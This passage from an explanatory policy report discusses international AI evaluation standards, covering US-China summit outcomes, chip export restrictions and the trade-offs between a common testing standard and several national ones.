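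The main result announced from Shenzhen later that month was an agreement between the two presidents, reported by Bessent, that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese account included a general promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Published accounts of the meeting mention no agreement on common tests, risk limits or auditors.

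An exchange of test methods could still be useful. If both countries defined a serious incident in the same way, each would know when to expect a warning. But a rival could also learn how to attack from detailed hacking tests, and neither government is likely to trust an auditor the other approved. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips on 16 November, days before the summit. Bessent then described some Chinese models as "dangerous" and said that keeping the American lead was the best defence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

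Separate groups of countries may form instead. Asia Times (2026) reports that China announced AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. If those partnerships grew to include testing, a developer could face Chinese-led standards in some markets and American or European ones in others. Governments can still test a rival's public models without an agreement, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3.

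### One standard or several?

The case for one standard rests partly on cost and partly on gaps between national rules. Illinois covers only catastrophic harm, and the Accord, as reported, does not list manipulation. A model could therefore harm people in a country in ways that its audit did not cover. A common list of subjects would make such omissions less likely. It would also let customers compare developers, and evaluators, who are scarce, would spend less time rewriting the same findings in different formats.

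The best argument for several standards is that nobody yet knows which one would work. Illinois, the EU and Britain are each trying a different approach. If one approach catches problems that the others miss, other governments can copy it. With a single standard written in 2026, every country might have made the same mistake.

Repeating a test also has some value as a safeguard. If one evaluation has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, two such evaluations that are fully independent have a 4% chance of both missing it. That benefit shrinks as evaluators standardise their tools and methods.

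Both a common standard and mutual recognition risk producing lenient rules. A common standard needs the consent of many governments, which may settle for what the least willing one accepts. Mutual recognition without common minimum requirements could be worse, because developers would have their audits done in whichever country made them easiest. Separate national checks avoid this second problem but cost more.

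A sensible compromise would be to standardise the evidence first and let each country decide how much risk to accept. Governments could agree on how evaluators record a model's version, the test's settings and the uncertainty in the results, and require developers to let approved authorities read the full results. Countries that had checked each other's work could then recognise each other's auditors, with a right to withdraw recognition after a bad audit.

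Britain and Canada would be a natural pair to try this. Each could accept the other's evaluation of one model, repeat a sample of the runs and publish how closely the results matched. Neither country requires frontier developers to be audited, so at first this would only spare a developer a second voluntary test.
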